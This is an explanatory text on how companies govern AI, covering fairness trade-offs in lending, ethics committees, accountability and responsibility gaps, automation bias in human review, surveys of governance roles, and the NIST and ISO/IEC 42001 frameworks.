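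The second case is hypothetical and concerns customers. A European phone company analyses callers' voices for anxiety and tells them it does this, as the law requires. When a caller sounds anxious, the software prompts the call-centre worker to offer phone insurance that few callers need, at €4 a month. Modulos' *The EU AI Act Prohibited Practices* explains that the AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm follows, and a loss of €48 a year probably does not qualify. Consumer law might still apply.

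The company picked these callers because they were easier to sell to. That is hard to reconcile with beneficence or with respect for their choices, even if, as the company could argue, good salespeople have always noticed a customer's mood and insurance may reassure a worried person. A useful check is whether the company would willingly tell the caller, "We offered you this because you sounded worried." It could use the same software to give anxious callers a more patient adviser.

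### Mittelstadt's objection

Principles do not settle either case. Burger King can appeal to beneficence, because customers get friendlier service, and its critics can appeal to autonomy. Mittelstadt argues that this problem is general, because AI ethics took its principles from medicine but lacks four things that make them work there: a common aim, established professional norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and enforceable accountability.

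Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a professional duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers' main duty is to their company and its shareholders. The same is true of a supermarket chain that uses a program to rank applicants for cashier jobs. If the program rejects a good cashier, both the chain and the applicant lose, but a chain with 300 applicants for five posts loses very little, while the applicant loses a job. Mittelstadt admits that hospitals also have budgets to meet, but replies that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to those budgets. If so, the common aim seems less important than the rules.

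The argument that AI lacks established professional norms is weaker for companies that use AI than for those that develop it. Medicine had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and revised its standards after atrocities such as the Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the effects of their choices. But the people who use AI in a company often work in older occupations with their own standards. A bank's model validators have had written standards since 2011, and a company doctor is still bound by medical ethics when software suggests the diagnosis. Marketing managers and most recruiters have no comparable tradition.

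Mittelstadt's third point is that each step from a principle to a working rule needs its own justification, because agreeing on the principle doesn't mean agreeing on the rule. Suppose the supermarket commits to fairness and autonomy. It might decide that a person must review every rejection, and then that a recruiter must spend at least two minutes on each. Another company with the same principles might let applicants ask for a review instead.

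Auditing is the main proposal for checking whether companies follow ethical principles. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a structured process that assesses an organisation's present or past behaviour "for consistency with relevant principles or norms". *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that companies audit themselves, before launch, against the principles they have declared. If a supermarket uses a program to screen job applications, for example, its auditor could draw 50 rejected applications at random and check whether a recruiter opened them, for how long, and whether the recruiter ever overruled the program.

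An audit makes a vague promise testable, but only after the company has chosen the rule to test against, so a company that promises little will pass easily. The audit does force the company to write down what it means by "fair" before it sees the results, which gives employees and customers something definite to dispute.

The situation Mittelstadt describes in his fourth point has changed most since 2019. Doctors who break the rules can lose their licences, whereas a software engineer expelled by their professional association can carry on working. He cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that codes of ethics made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. The AI Act and the American state laws now provide some enforcement, but only of their own requirements. The AI Act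 doesn't seem to penalise the phone company for its insurance sales, so his objection still holds for conduct the law doesn't cover, unless companies enforce their own principles.

He suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems. This would not have stopped the recruiter who ranked CVs with a sales tool, because the developers did nothing wrong. His proposal that AI ethics should question organisations and their business aims, as well as the conduct of individual developers, better suits companies that buy AI.

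### When two kinds of fairness conflict

A company that wants to be fair may still have to choose between two reasonable definitions of fairness. Suppose a lender refuses every applicant whom a model flags as likely to default. There are two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 40% of group A and 20% of group B would default. The model seems to treat the groups alike, because in both it flags 60% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default.

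In group A, 400 people would default, and the model flags 240 of them. Those 240 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 300 people, 60 of whom would have repaid. The group has 600 people who would repay, so the lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. The same calculation for group B gives a much lower figure.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 400 | 200 |
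| Would repay | 600 | 800 |
| Defaulters the model flags (60%) | 240 | 120 |
| Everyone the model flags | 300 | 150 |
| Good payers wrongly refused | 60 | 30 |
| Share of good payers wrongly refused | 10% | 3.75% |

A reliable borrower in group A is therefore more than two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group B. The general formula is:

**share of good payers wrongly refused = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c**

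Here p is the share of the group that would default, v is the share of flagged people who would default, and c is the share of defaulters whom the model flags. For group A this gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.6 = 0.10, and for group B 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.6 = 0.0375.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova examined software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and she showed that because of this difference, a score that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error rates. In lending, the same conflict disappears if the groups default equally often or if the model never flags a good payer, but neither is likely.

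The lender could remove the gap by giving up one of the other equalities. If it kept flags 80% reliable in both groups but wrongly refused only 3.75% of good payers in group A, it could flag only 90 of that group's 400 defaulters and would lend to 150 more people who would not repay. Or it could refuse more good payers in group B until their rate also reached 10%, which would harm 50 people and help nobody in group A. Using a different cut-off for each group may also be unlawful discrimination. Legal bias tests often use a different measure, the share of each group that is approved, which here is 70% for A and 85% for B.

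Each measure addresses a different concern. The lender wants a flag to mean the same thing whoever receives it, while a good payer in group A wants the same chance of a loan as a good payer in group B. Neither the formula nor the principle of justice settles which concern matters more. The answer may depend on why the default rates differ, for example because group A has suffered years of low pay, and on how much harm a refusal does. A lender can also reduce the conflict by having staff check flagged applications or by offering smaller loans. Unless someone chooses between the measures deliberately, whoever sets the model's cut-off will make that choice without meaning to.

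### What an ethics committee can do

Some companies bring such choices to an ethics committee. According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), these committees develop standard procedures, approve projects and monitor them afterwards, but may lack the expertise to judge a particular case. The software company SAP has both an internal committee and a board of outside advisers, according to *SCOR* (2025). Outsiders know the systems less well than insiders but risk less by objecting. A retailer's committee probably needs only a few managers and one or two outsiders, perhaps including someone who has worked on the tills.

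Committees differ most in their powers. Some only advise, others can delay a project, and a few can stop one. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) argues that a board reduces risk more if its interpretation of the company's principles is binding, and if the principles are public so that outsiders can hold the company to them. Where a committee only advises, the company could at least require managers to give written reasons for rejecting its advice.

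Timing and access also affect what an ethics review can achieve. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at American technology companies. One joined the review of a major product three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The same person described teams that withheld the version of a system customers would use, so the reviewers wrote their own scripts to collect its output. A company that buys AI should hold its review before it signs the contract, when it can still ask the provider for a test account or decide not to buy.

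The interviewees found it much easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed, because product managers had the final say. They succeeded mainly when a law required the change, when it also made the product better, or when a scandal had frightened the company. Legal arguments worked best. One interviewee said that a single lawyer citing a regulation could override any executive. Another, a product manager, said there was "virtually no way" to get the work done when there was no near-term legal risk and a strong trade-off between fairness and the product's results.

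Ethics teams therefore seem to have least influence where the law sets no rules, which is where companies most need them. This evidence is limited because product managers on the other side of the disputes might describe them differently. A supermarket's committee may also meet less resistance because the company isn't racing to launch an AI product. But *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), another interview-based study of technology companies, found much the same. Ethics staff there relied on personal influence because they had no formal authority, and they often put their careers at risk.

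A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether advisers influenced a company's decision. In October 2025 the company set up a council of outside experts on mental health and technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that the council would advise but the company would make the decisions. Hours later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for erotic conversations in ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

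The council unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the feature but said it was still coming. Later that month, after staff and investors had also objected, it shelved the feature indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The age check was another obstacle. It misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, and could have let in about 12 million of the 100 million under-age users each week.

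The experts had a clearer effect on parental controls, which OpenAI already wanted to build. When it introduced them, it asked some of the experts which controls to build first, and their comments changed the tone of its messages to parents.

### Ethics as public relations

Harsher critics say committees are weak because companies never meant them to be strong. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes "ethics-washing" as using ethics to gain a reputation without accepting any binding constraint. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021) makes the more serious charge of "ethics lobbying", in which companies promise to regulate themselves in order to delay or weaken legislation.

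*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites a researcher who observed ethics events in Silicon Valley and routinely heard people present ethics as a way to stave off government regulation. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that talk of "ethical AI" served the industry's effort to avoid enforceable limits.

This is good evidence that some people hoped ethics would prevent legislation, but weaker evidence that it did. In Europe, the Commission's expert group proposed its principles for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the AI Act entered into force five years later. The principles may even have made legislation easier by giving officials a shared vocabulary. The United States still has no general AI law, but disagreements in Congress and between parties could explain that even if corporate ethics had no effect.

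In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) gives a less cynical account of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, arguing that sincere ethical review can lose its authority as competition shortens deadlines and managers put the launch first. The study relies on public documents, which cannot show what happened in meetings. Interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues support the argument with accounts from insiders. Several interviewees had lost their jobs in layoffs, and others said that economic pressure made their companies treat ethics work as optional.

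The two explanations call for different remedies. If a company uses ethics as advertising, better committee rules will change little, and outsiders need laws or publicity to change its behavior. If a sincere company keeps overruling its reviewers under pressure, it can protect them by letting only the board of directors overturn their objections. In either case, regulation helps the people who do ethics work, because managers listen most to arguments based on legal duties.

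Outsiders can test a company's sincerity about ethics by asking for AI projects that it dropped, delayed or changed at a cost because of an ethical objection. A single example proves little, since companies choose which ones to share. But a company that has published principles for years and can't name any has given people little reason to believe that the principles affect its decisions.

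## Who answers for AI inside a company

A court or regulator can hold a company responsible for its AI, but people inside the company have to explain what went wrong and fix it. Companies often call themselves accountable without saying who those people are. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, which lets somebody hold it to account. Any company can claim the virtue, so the mechanism is what to look for.

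Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be one person, such as a manager, or a body such as a court or a board. It need not impose the consequences itself. An auditor, for example, can report to somebody who will. Consequences can also be informal, like a damaged reputation, but if none are possible, the actor is only supplying information.

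Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but his definition suits companies well, and it excludes much of what they call accountability. Publishing a list of AI systems is transparency rather than accountability, because no specific person or body has to examine the list. Consulting staff before a launch is participation, because there is no conduct to judge yet. A spending limit controls managers without making them explain anything. Accountability for an AI tool depends on who must explain its use, to whom, what that person or body can ask, and what can happen if the explanation is poor.

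### Three ways accountability fails

Suppose a lender's new credit-scoring tool wrongly refuses hundreds of reliable borrowers. The vendor's engineers trained the model, and an analyst matched the lender's data to the vendor's fields. A product manager chose the cut-off score, procurement accepted the vendor's test results, and loan officers confirmed the refusals. Each did a small part and can blame the others. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands.

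Bovens lists four ways a forum, such as a court, can assign responsibility when many people contributed to a decision. A court usually holds the whole organisation responsible, so it doesn't have to work out who did what. A forum can also blame the person at the top, who may have known nothing, or any member of the group, which is rarely fair. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. This is the fairest method, but it takes the most work and depends on records of who decided what.

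Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that individuals have fewer good excuses than people assume. If "someone else would have done it" were a valid excuse, everybody could use it and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is a poor excuse when someone could have foreseen the general kind of mistake. The product manager did not need to know which borrowers the tool would refuse, only that a cut-off designed for another lender's customers often works badly.

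Even so, each person's fault may seem tiny compared with the harm. Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to oversee how the organisation works, and holding them responsible if they leave known defects in place. They need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people learn most about an organisation from colleagues they are close to. Thompson admits that this adds more people to the process, though their duties are clearer.

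Thompson also criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have torn the commission apart. Companies face a similar choice on a smaller scale after a software failure. Many engineering teams hold "blameless" reviews so that people speak freely. These reviews are good for finding a technical cause, but somebody else still has to ask whether the tool's owner ignored a warning.

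**The responsibility gap.** When many people are involved, it can be hard to tell who was at fault, and sometimes perhaps nobody was. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The user of an ordinary machine controls it by following the manual, and the manufacturer answers for defects. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive, who misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its program since the sale. Matthias argues that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed.

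Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, replies that unpredictability does not excuse carelessness. An engineer who puts a self-driving vehicle on the road without trying to reduce the risks is to blame for the injuries it causes, even if she could not have predicted them. A gap can arise only where everyone took proper care, and Königs says that those who believe in gaps have not specified when that happens. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that technology creates any gap. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some gaps because machines can relieve people of choices in which every option is wrong, though refusing a loan is seldom such a choice.

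Königs's reply is convincing for most tools that companies buy. A credit model usually changes when its vendor updates it, and the lender can arrange to hear about updates. A chatbot is less predictable. The company can't foresee every wrong answer, but it can measure how often the chatbot gives one, and someone at the company is careless if this isn't measured.

However, blame is only part of the problem. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) covers gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain themselves to one another, in public bodies' duty to explain themselves to citizens, and in people's awareness of their own duties. For example, a loan officer may be unable to tell a borrower why an AI tool refused the loan, whoever is at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in blame long before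 machine learning.

**The moral crumple zone.** In other cases the blame falls on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a worker who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column by John Naughton, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner, and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

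An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but Uber had designed a job in which one person watched a car that almost always drove itself. A loan officer who confirms 200 of an AI tool's recommendations a day is in a similar position, so the lender needs to decide who answers for the tool before anything goes wrong.

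### Who does what

Large companies usually divide the work between six roles. Titles vary, and a small firm may give one person several of them.

| Role | Job | Answers to | Power over a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Decides what the tool is for and answers for its results | Senior management | Can stop it at any time |
| Compliance and risk staff | Interpret the law, set limits, test the tool | Chief compliance or risk officer | Should be able to stop it |
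| AI committee | Approves risky uses and settles disputes | Executive team | Can refuse it or attach conditions |
| Chief AI officer | Leads AI strategy and often runs the committee | Chief executive | Varies widely |
| Internal audit | Checks whether the others did their jobs | Board's audit committee | Reports only |
| Board | Oversees management and the main risks | Shareholders and courts | Can replace executives |

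The owner named in the AI inventory should not be an IT manager, who can keep a credit tool running but has no reason to know whether it rejects the right applicants. Someone other than the owner has to check the tool, because the owner benefits when it approves more loans or saves staff time. Owners tend to think a signature from compliance transfers responsibility, so the approval form should state that the owner is still responsible for the results.

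Committees bring back the problem of many hands. If nine people approve a tool by consensus, none of them may feel responsible for it. A named chair who takes the decision, with a written record of any dissent, gives the executive team someone to question.

The chief AI officer's position is awkward if the job is both to spread AI through the company and to restrain it. Someone whose bonus depends on adoption should not have the last word on safety. BSI (2026), the British standards body, counted more than 20,000 senior job titles on LinkedIn that mention AI. But a job title is a weak sign of authority, and BSI also found that in most organisations responsibility for AI remains scattered and it is unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. An NTT Data executive told Computer Weekly that most firms add ethical oversight to somebody's existing job, often in data governance or legal.

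Internal auditors can question everyone else only if they did not design the checks. In a firm too small to have auditors, at least one person besides the one who gains from a tool should check it.

### One credit tool from request to retirement

For example, a lender that receives 400 loan applications a day and wants to buy a scoring tool could reasonably arrange the roles as follows.

| Stage | Who decides | Who can stop it | Who hears about it |
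|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Head of consumer lending, who becomes the owner | Owner's manager | Compliance, privacy, security |
| Testing | Independent tester in the risk department | Chief risk officer | Owner, committee |
| Approval | Committee chair | Any executive, by appeal to the chief executive | Procurement, which then signs the contract |
| Daily use | Owner | Owner, risk staff or the duty manager | Committee, every quarter |
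| Fault | Duty manager switches it off | – | Owner at once; risk and compliance the same day; the vendor; regulators if the law requires |
| Restart | Committee chair, after a new test | Chief risk officer | Duty managers, loan officers |
| Retirement | Owner, with the committee's agreement | Legal, if a dispute needs the records | Vendor, IT, inventory manager |

The tester runs the tool on 10,000 past loans whose outcomes the lender knows. The test leaves out applicants the lender refused, because the lender never learned how they would have repaid. The committee approves the tool for personal loans of up to $20,000, provided that a loan officer reads every refusal of someone with a short credit history and the lender stops using the tool if its refusal rate moves more than five percentage points from the tested rate of 30%.

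Eight months later the vendor updates the model overnight, and the refusal rate jumps to 45%, which means 60 extra refusals a day. If stopping the tool requires a committee that meets monthly, about 1,300 people could be affected in 22 working days. A duty manager who switches it off after two hours of an eight-hour day limits the number to about 15. Applications then go back to the old scorecard, which is slower but still works because the company kept it running.

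The lender therefore lets many people stop the tool but very few restart it. It also has to tolerate false alarms, because a duty manager who got into trouble for one will wait for certainty next time. Afterwards the owner explains to the committee why nobody had arranged to hear about updates. The committee can ask for the contract and monitoring reports, and can take the tool away from the owner. If customers suffered harm, the chief risk officer explains the episode to the board's risk committee.

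### What Delaware expects of directors

Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law governs what their directors owe the company. In 1996 a Delaware court said in a case about the health-care company Caremark that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings problems to their attention. The state's Supreme Court confirmed the duty in 2006. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up such a system, or if they consciously ignore what it reports. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must show bad faith, not just carelessness, so most of these suits fail.

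In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, although it was central to a company that made only ice cream. In 2022 a lower court dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software firm that hackers had used to reach its customers. The plaintiffs alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. The judge distinguished failing to prevent the company from breaking the law from failing to guard against a business risk.

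These cases concern ice cream and hacking, so applying them to AI is an inference. A lender's credit model is central to its business and can break discrimination law, so its board should receive regular reports on the model and follow up on any warnings. A poor sales forecast from an AI tool is an ordinary business risk. As more states regulate automated decisions, more AI failures will be breaches of law, and SolarWinds will protect directors less.

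A 2023 ruling about McDonald's held that officers have the same duty of oversight as directors, within their own areas. A chief AI officer who learned that a hiring tool was rejecting applicants unlawfully and did not report it could be sued. Since 2025, shareholders who ask to inspect a company's records get mainly formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so directors who discuss AI only informally will struggle to show that they tried to oversee it. The law firm Ashurst advises that directors need not be technologists but should understand where the company uses AI, what the risks are and how its governance works in practice.

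Shareholders and the courts meet Bovens's definition of a forum, but the duty is owed to the company, so a borrower whom the tool wrongly refused cannot sue under it.

### When human reviewers catch errors

The lender's committee relied on loan officers to read some of the refusals, and European and American rules on automated decisions also rely on human review. Experiments cast doubt on how much such review catches.

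Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with the help of suggestions presented as coming from AI. In the main set, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25%, and even the most experienced only 46%.

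In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not choosing future colleagues, so real recruiters might take more care.

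For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, because they spent less time on each CV and accepted the AI's choice more readily. A company that improves its AI may therefore weaken its human review without noticing.

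Reviewers also tend to miss rare errors. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Errors are just as rare for people reviewing a credit tool that is right 99% of the time.

People do catch errors in some settings. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of possible neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overruling some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. These errors happened in real work, unlike those in the suggestions given to the radiologists. The staff also had other information, including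 what the caller had told them. A loan officer who sees only the score and the data behind it has little to check the score against.

Asking people to think before they see the AI's answer also helps. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared designs with 199 participants. People who had to decide first, wait or ask for the AI's suggestion accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received it with an explanation. Participants liked the first three designs least, so managers should expect complaints. Explanations alone are unreliable because a plausible one can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

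*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), an analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A company should therefore find out whether people or the AI are better at spotting each kind of error, and assign reviewers to errors they can spot.

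This gives the lender a reason to review fewer cases more carefully. If the tool refuses 120 people a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing every refusal takes 20 hours, or nearly three full-time officers. One officer could instead review the 40 or so cases where the tool is least reliable, first noting a provisional view based only on the application. The lender can also mix in a few applications with known errors, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans, and count how many the officers catch. If officers overrule none of the tool's decisions in 5,000 cases, either the tool is almost perfect or the officers aren't really reviewing its decisions.

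### What surveys show

ISACA (2026) polled 681 IT auditors, security staff and similar professionals in Europe in February. When asked who would ultimately be accountable if an AI system caused harm, 38% named the board or an executive and 20% did not know. Some 42% were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 11% were completely confident. At 40% of the organisations, humans approved most AI actions in advance, but the experiments above give reason to ask what that approval involves.

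As in ISACA's larger worldwide poll, most respondents (59%) did not know how quickly their organisation could stop an AI system after a security incident, while 21% said it could do so within half an hour. These answers don't justify ISACA's conclusion that a faulty system could run for more than half an hour at most organisations, because an auditor may not know something that the engineers do. The lack of knowledge is still worrying, since the person who notices a fault has to know whom to call. In ISACA's worldwide poll, 38% were confident in their board's understanding of AI risks and its action on them.

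An older survey is more encouraging. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from the IAPP and Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. In that survey, 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance, and half of the people doing this work worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. The report found no settled best practice for organising them.

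Only 10% of IAPP's respondents cited a lack of board support as a difficulty, but 35% said that AI governance was not represented at senior levels. 44% cited the lack of a clear mandate as an obstacle to reporting on AI governance. Boards appear to favour AI governance in principle more often than they assign someone to do it. The respondents were mostly people with an interest in the field, so the 77% probably overstates how common AI governance work was.

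The most detailed evidence on roles comes from *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (Frimpong and Botchey, 2026), a survey of senior managers at 351 organisations. In North America, 41% of organisations had someone leading responsible AI, but about 1% had a specialist algorithm auditor. In Europe, the figures were 28% and 4%. The most senior AI governance role was in the top executive team at 22 organisations, but was most often at vice-president or director level. Seventy-nine respondents did not know whom the role reported to.

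Only 58 respondents said the role could approve or veto AI systems, while 113 called it advisory but influential and 39 called it symbolic. The 58 are 17% of all 351 organisations and 20% of the 285 that answered the question. Judging by the study's groupings, only about 214 organisations had any formal role, so some respondents must have described the powers of a role they had not reported. The 58 would be 27% of those 214.

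The way Frimpong and Botchey found respondents probably also makes these roles look more common than they are. They looked for organisations that visibly used AI or advertised jobs in governing it, then asked respondents to pass the survey on. However, about 45 of the organisations did not use AI and so had less need of such roles, which may have lowered the figures.

The organisations also rated the maturity of their own governance from one to five. The 72 with no formal roles averaged 2.94, the 113 that had built some roles into their operations averaged 2.57, and a group of 87 with mostly nominal governance averaged 1.92. Organisations may notice gaps only after appointing someone to look for them. Whatever the reason, these self-ratings are poor evidence of who is accountable for AI inside a company.

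### When the named person does not decide

Surveys of roles count the positions on the organisation chart. Shariff (2026) points out in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that a company can match every control to the right regulation even if the person named in the control never exercises it. The framework is one independent researcher's proposal, and nobody has yet tested it in a company.

Shariff's example is a consumer goods company where country managers may approve discounts of up to 10% and a regional director must approve anything larger. The company has just promoted a new regional director, but sales staff still call the previous one, whom they trust, and the software may still list that person as the approver. Managers often agree urgent discounts by phone and enter them in the system afterwards. Sales and finance calculate the percentage from different prices, so they disagree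 about which discounts need the director's approval. The policy is clear, so an auditor who read only the policy would find none of these problems.

People usually work around mismatches between documented and real authority without thinking. Software that follows the documented rules cannot, so Shariff argues that companies should find the mismatches before they let AI act on anyone's authority. Under the framework, a company would compare a year of recorded approvals with the emails behind them, map who actually talks to whom, and interview staff about whom they would consult. It would turn the results into a score for the size of the mismatch, called the DNA-Coefficient. The business, technical and governance sides would each have to confirm a score before anyone used it.

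The score is the least convincing part, because it is unclear how to weigh a phone call against an outdated permission. Mapping staff communications would also raise the problems of employee monitoring. The lender could do the underlying check much more simply, by taking the last 20 times somebody overruled or stopped its credit tool and asking the people involved who really decided. If the answer is usually a deputy whom no document mentions, the owner can take the decisions back or the lender can give the deputy formal authority. The deputy may well be the better choice, but would then have to explain the decisions to the committee.

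## The three main governance instruments and how they differ

The people responsible for a company's AI need guidance, and many start from one of three documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary method for managing AI risk. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how to run AI governance as a management system that an outside auditor can certify. The third document, the EU's AI Act, is the only one that is law.

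The Act sets out what a company must do by law, ISO/IEC 42001 describes how it should govern AI, and the NIST framework describes how it should manage the risks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) disputes the idea that following one more or less means following the others, which readers could easily conclude from the tables consultants sell that match the documents line by line.

### The NIST framework

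NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after Congress had directed it to write one. The framework is meant for organisations of any size and sector, including those that only use AI. It describes a trustworthy AI system as one that works accurately and consistently, does not endanger people, and withstands attacks and faults. People can find out how the system reaches its results and who is responsible for them. The system also protects privacy and treats people fairly, which includes keeping harmful bias in check. These qualities can conflict. For example, a simple model is easier to explain but may predict less accurately, so the company has to decide how much of each quality it needs. The framework's practical part has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which NIST breaks down into 72 short statements of what a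 company should achieve.

The Govern function applies to the whole company, while the other functions apply to each AI system separately. Under Govern, a supermarket chain would write its AI policy, keep an inventory of its AI systems, name owners, train staff, and decide what to require of suppliers and how to retire old systems.

To map its CV-ranking program, the chain describes what the program is for, where it will run, whom it affects and what could go wrong, including if somebody uses it for another purpose. It should then know enough to decide whether to use the program at all. It loses much of that choice if it maps the program after signing the contract.

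To measure the risks, the chain picks tests and repeats them. It might compare pass rates by sex and age, check how many shortlisted people turn out to be good cashiers, and count how often recruiters overrule the ranking. People who did not build the system should take part in the assessment. The chain also records what it cannot measure, such as how many good cashiers gave up applying after several automatic rejections.

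Suppose the tests show that the program passes 40% of applicants under fifty and 28% of older ones. Under the manage function, the chain decides how to respond. It can reduce the risk, for example by hiding graduation dates from the program. It can also shift some of the cost to the provider by contract, stop using the program, or accept the gap, which would expose it to an age discrimination claim. The chain also plans how to switch the program off and handle incidents.

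The framework does not specify which controls to adopt or how to document them for an audit, as Secure Controls Framework's *AI Governance Frameworks* (2026) points out. The publisher offers a free catalogue of controls, so it has an interest in this gap, but the point is correct. For example, one of the 72 outcomes is that a company evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but the framework sets no pass mark, sample size or frequency. A company that tests every month and one that tested once in 2024 can both say they follow the framework, and no certificate distinguishes them.

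**The Generative AI Profile.** In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI. Dhiman counts twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions in it, each linked to one of the four functions. Some areas, such as help with making chemical weapons, mainly concern developers, but others are familiar to any company with a chatbot. "Confabulation" is the profile's word for false statements that a system makes with confidence, like the refund advice that Air Canada's chatbot gave. NIST suggests checking the sources and citations in a system's output before and after launch, which would probably have caught the invented references in Deloitte's report. The profile also covers leaks of personal data, people who trust the system too much, and components whose origin the company does not know. A small company is unlikely to manage more than 200 actions, so a retailer with one customer-service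 chatbot would do better to choose a dozen and carry them out.

NIST is now revising the 2023 framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The group of outcomes on workforce diversity under the govern function and the one on environmental impact under measure are likely to change. The plan did not name fairness or harmful bias, so a company's bias tests will probably still have a place in the new version. Companies that have linked their own controls to NIST's numbered outcomes will have to check every link.

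In April 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announced a concept note for a further profile on critical infrastructure. President Trump's order of September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" has had less effect on the framework so far. On 30 September, NIST's *Super intelligence* page had a new title but still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In *AI by any other name?*, the privacy lawyer Dickey notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, so companies have little reason to rewrite their policies.

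### ISO/IEC 42001

A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to pursue an aim and correct itself when it falls short. Many companies already have one for quality (ISO 9001) or information security (ISO/IEC 27001). ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same structure to AI, so a company already certified for information security can extend its existing audits and management reviews to cover AI.

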